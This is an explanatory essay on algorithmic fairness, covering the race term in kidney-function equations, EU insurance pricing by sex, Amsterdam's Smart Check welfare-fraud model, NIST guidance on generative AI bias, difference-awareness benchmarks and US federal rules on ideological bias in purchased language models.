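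Part of the disagreement is about facts. Almås and colleagues found that people also have different beliefs about what causes inequality. Two people who both want to reward merit could disagree about a hiring test because one thinks the scores reflect effort and the other thinks they reflect expensive schooling. Judgments may also differ because people apply similar principles in different circumstances. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that in small communities, where people deal with each other for years, a fair balance over time may matter more than a fair result in each exchange.

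The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) grants its rights to everyone, regardless of local custom and without distinction of race, sex, religion, birth or other status. Even before its adoption, the American Anthropological Association warned that it might reflect only Western values. Sambasivan and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI research, which borrowed terms such as "disparate impact" from US law. AI research also often classifies skin tone with a scale that doctors developed to measure sensitivity to ultraviolet light, which does not suit the range of Indian skin tones.

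But this criticism does not require relativism. Sambasivan and colleagues condemn caste oppression, which many Indians have long accepted, and draw on the work of B. R. Ambedkar, who led the movement against it. If a society's prevailing norms determined what was fair, Ambedkar would have been wrong to oppose caste oppression. A company that defers to "local culture" may end up deferring to the most powerful people in that culture.

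A universal principle may still need local knowledge to be useful. The UN convention against racial discrimination prohibits discrimination based on "descent" but does not mention caste. In 2002 the committee that monitors the convention stated that "descent" includes caste, but India's government disagrees.

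## How the application changes what counts as fair

Even people who share a culture may accept the use of a characteristic in one decision and reject it in another. According to ISO/IEC TR 24027, profiling job applicants by age can be unacceptable, but age can be critical when doctors evaluate a treatment. A hospital that ignored age when choosing drug doses would treat everyone the same and put older patients at risk.

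ISO and IEC advise organisations to consider adapting a system to its use, but they do not explain what separates the two cases. Comparing them suggests four questions:

- Is the good scarce? An employer with one vacancy can favour a younger applicant only at somebody else's expense. A doctor who lowers an older patient's dose takes nothing from other patients.
- Which error hurts whom? A wrongly rejected applicant loses a job, while the employer may never notice the mistake. A patient suffers if the dose is too high or too low, so a more accurate prediction helps the person it is about.
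- Is the group difference real and relevant? Kidneys tend to work less well with age, which affects how fast the body clears a drug. Age says little about how well someone does office work, and an employer can test that directly.
- Can the person contest the result? A patient can question the dose or see another doctor. A rejected applicant rarely learns that age played a part.

The answers do not justify using group membership in every medical decision. American doctors used race to estimate kidney function for about two decades before their professional bodies told them to stop.

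### Race in the kidney-function equation

Kidneys filter a waste compound called creatinine out of the blood. Laboratories use the amount left in a blood sample to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much the kidneys filter per minute. A lower GFR means worse kidney function, and a US patient can start building up time on the transplant waiting list when it is 20 or below.

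In 1999, researchers added an adjustment for Black patients to a common equation for estimating kidney function. They relied on a false theory about creatinine and on studies with few Black participants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). A 2009 equation multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The White patient qualifies for transplant waiting time because the result is below the cutoff of 20. The Black patient's result becomes 20.9, so that patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.3.

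In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The participants' estimated filtration rates would have reached the threshold sooner without the race term.

The difference behind the adjustment was partly real, since Black adults have higher creatinine levels on average. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that simply deleting the race term makes an equation underestimate their kidney function more. However, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study, found that deleting the term did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. Race is a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference, so an adjustment that fits one country's patients may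 not fit another's.

*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes a task force that two US kidney organisations set up in 2020. It recommended that all US laboratories use a new equation, for which researchers had refitted the whole equation without race. They kept age and sex, so even here the objection was only to race and not to every group characteristic.

The new equation moved people in both directions. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* compared the old and new results for adults in the US military health system:

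| Estimated GFR | Change in number of Black adults | Change in number of non-Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| 45–59 | +74.4% | −32.3% |
| 30–44 | +37.8% | −28.1% |
| 20–29 | +12.4% | −24.9% |
| Below 20 | +32.6% | −28.4% |

More Black patients can now get a diagnosis and see a specialist early. But the equation tends to overestimate kidney function in other patients, which may delay their diagnosis. In *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of the patients studied no longer met the criteria for chronic kidney disease. Underestimates do harm too, since a doctor may reduce a drug dose unnecessarily or turn down a healthy kidney donor.

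A better measurement could avoid much of this trade-off. The English study found no evidence that accuracy differed between ethnic groups when the equations also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. The test costs more and is not widely available. But a health system that pays for it can improve accuracy for one group without taking anything from another, because diagnoses are not scarce.

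Donated kidneys are scarce. In July 2022, the US transplant network banned the use of equations with a race term to estimate candidates' kidney function. In January 2023, it introduced a policy to correct the waiting times of Black candidates, according to a presentation by the national transplant registry (SRTR, 2024). A candidate qualifies if old records contain a kidney function estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term.

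By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time, HealthDay reports. The median gain was 1.7 years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the change, then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, which suggests that the correction did not reduce their chances of a transplant. However, transplants became more common overall during this period, which may have hidden a small loss.

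Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some of the others had no earlier results because their kidney disease went undiagnosed until their kidneys failed, and some may have had results that nobody could find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one centre lacked the necessary laboratory records, so the right to a correction was of little use to them.

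The two reforms reflect different ideas of equality. Removing race from the equation treats patients with the same blood results alike. Hospitals had to consider race again to make up for the delays, because the multiplier had delayed only Black patients.

### Insurance: pricing risk or sharing it

Even when two groups cost different amounts to insure, that difference can be an unacceptable reason to charge them different prices. Suppose a car insurer has 100 male and 100 female customers, and claims average €600 a year per man and €400 per woman. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the insurer could charge each group its own average or charge everyone €500.

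Defenders of risk pricing consider the first option fair because neither group subsidises the other. This option resembles calibration, since each group's price matches its average cost. Defenders of solidarity reply that nobody chooses their sex, and that a careful young man should not have to pay for other men's accidents.

A single price can also drive away low-risk customers. If 50 of the women give up driving because €500 is too much, the average cost of insuring the remaining customers rises to €533. More low-risk customers may then leave, which pushes the price up again. This matters less where the law requires insurance, because most drivers have to stay in the pool.

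A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services required insurers to stop using sex to set individual premiums and benefits. It let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of the exception. In March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception would be invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court ruled this way because the exception had no end date and so let member states put off equal treatment indefinitely, not because it found the statistics wrong.

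Whether equal prices favour men or women depends on the product. Young women lost their discount on car insurance, but women gained from equal rates on annuities, which pay a pension for life. Women had received less per year because they live longer on average.

The ruling applies only to sex, and EU equality directives do not prevent a car insurer from setting prices by age. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling also let insurers use factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, an insurer can charge more for a powerful engine even if more men drive such cars. It could not charge by a driver's height, because height would mainly indicate the driver's sex. This is close to the test for proxy variables, which is whether a feature still predicts the outcome within each group.

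### Welfare fraud: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In welfare screening, a false positive means that an applicant is investigated needlessly. Officials in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. In 2019, the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to choose which applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

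The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an audit of the model, for which the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data. These are the results for the first version:

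| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

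That choice fits the harm, but equal false positive shares can hide unequal risks for innocent applicants. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have faced a 28% risk of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% risk.

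To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of records in the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for the other applications. After this change, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, but the gap between parents and non-parents had grown.

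In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias, though chance may have played some part because there were so few applications.

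The city ended the pilot in November 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that members of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but the official in charge said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers decide whom to flag. The city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so stopping the pilot did not end discrimination. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

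In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the whole project. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No choice of fairness measure could have answered that objection. The city followed the council's advice on details, such as removing age from the features, but still built the model.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested searching instead for people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. The data and methods might be similar, but someone would get an unnecessary letter after a false positive and go without benefits they were due after a false negative. The city would then have good reason to compare true positive rates instead.

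### When there is no single decision

In each of these applications, an auditor can count the results for every group. But a general-purpose chatbot drafts letters, explains laws and draws pictures, often without producing a yes or no that an auditor could count. Users also cannot see what other people received, so someone who gets worse advice may never suspect it.

The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1, is a voluntary guide to applying the framework to such systems. One of its twelve risks is "harmful bias and homogenization", which combines three problems:

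- A model amplifies existing biases. For example, image generators have shown too few women when users asked for pictures of chief executives or judges.
- A model works less well for some groups or languages.
- A model's outputs are too uniform, which can make them wrong or reinforce a bias.

When many organisations use the same model, they can all wrongly reject the same person. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which uses a model that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, the chance of ten wrongful rejections is about one in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%. An auditor who tested each employer separately would find the same error rate in both cases.

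NIST also explains that people disagree about whether a gap is harmful because they compare it with different baselines. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives excellent advice in English and mediocre advice in Somali. Somali speakers are worse off than English speakers, but perhaps better off than they would be without a chatbot. If the hospital then dismisses its Somali interpreter, Somali speakers may be worse off than before the chatbot. NIST concentrates on examples of this last kind, in which someone is clearly worse off with an AI system than without one. Harm is easier to establish in these cases, but an organisation that used this comparison as its only test could ignore very unequal benefits.

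NIST suggests testing with benchmarks suited to the application, trials with different groups, and vague prompts such as "leader" that may bring out a stereotype. When a chatbot's output feeds into a yes-or-no decision, NIST also recommends the usual statistical measures of fairness.

### Treating groups identically when they differ

Many tests of chatbots change the group named in a question and count any change in the answer as bias. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. Treating groups identically can be a mistake, as in the paper's example of a chatbot that wrongly claimed military fitness requirements were the same for men and women.

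The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as when US law lets a religious organisation hire only members of its own faith. The other four depend on values, such as which of two insults is more harmful. Two scores summarise the results:

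difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was due)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly does so in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 for difference awareness.

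Of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Instructions to be unbiased usually reduced models' difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation might change its answer to "neither sex". Instructions to notice differences led models to also make distinctions where they should not have. An employer therefore can't rely on a general instruction such as "avoid bias" to make a chatbot fair.

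Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the scores do not describe current products. Half the sets also deal specifically with the United States. A deeper objection applies to the value questions, such as one where the "correct" answer is that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Someone who believes in formal equality would choose "no additional effort" and could reasonably deny that this is wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values, and advise against averaging the eight scores.

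### Ideological bias in US government purchasing

The US government has adopted a competing concept of bias for the language models it buys. In July 2025, the same month it told NIST to revise its framework, the White House issued the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order aims to keep these models free of "ideological biases or social agendas", among which it counts diversity, equity and inclusion.

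In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

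| | Harmful bias (NIST) | Ideological bias (federal purchasing) |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Damage to people, organisations or society | Inaccurate or politically slanted answers |
| Does intent matter? | No | Yes for neutrality, no for truth-seeking |
| Typical comparison | Results for different groups | Answers to opposing political requests |

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on the principles in May. A seller must provide documents about the model and its acceptable use, resources for users, and a way to report violations. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

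OMB's text lists the results of political bias tests among the additional information an agency may request, whereas the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that sellers must measure and disclose political bias. An agency may also ask about changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules, which could include corrections for the EU's AI Act.

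Supporters reasonably argue that a public agency serves people of all political views and should not give them answers with a hidden slant. The White House also argued in the order that choosing what the government buys is different from regulating private companies' models. The rules leave developers some freedom by letting them disclose a viewpoint instead of removing it.

Critics can reply that the government is not neutral when it decides which ideas are ideological. The order lists the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of diversity, equity and inclusion, while NIST's guidance treats both as possible sources of harmful bias. A developer that corrects a model for either one might worry about losing federal contracts and change the model for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions. This worry may be exaggerated, since OMB's guidance does not ban tests or corrections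 for group bias, but the broad wording gives developers little certainty.

The two concepts sometimes lead to the same judgment. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. These pictures would count as a failure of historical accuracy under the order, and Wang and colleagues consider them a failure to recognise a real difference between groups.

Developers often measure political even-handedness with pairs of opposing requests, a method OMB also mentions. A tester might ask for one essay for stricter gun control and another against it, then compare their quality and whether the model refuses either. If the model writes 98 of 100 essays for one side and 80 of 100 for the other, the refusal rates differ by 18 percentage points. Anthropic published a test with 1,350 such pairs in November 2025. It used one of its own models to grade the answers, so the grader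 could share the tested model's slant. OpenAI's test, published the month before, had about 500 questions and also checked whether a model presented political opinions as its own or dismissed the user's view.

Equal treatment is a sensible aim when people disagree about values, but not when one side has the facts wrong. A model that defended the claims "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" equally well would look even-handed but violate the principle of truth-seeking. Anyone testing a model for equal treatment therefore has to decide first which questions are matters of opinion. Whether a model seems fair also depends on which positions are compared. A chatbot that treats the two main US parties' positions on health insurance equally could still seem slanted in a country where every major party supports public coverage.
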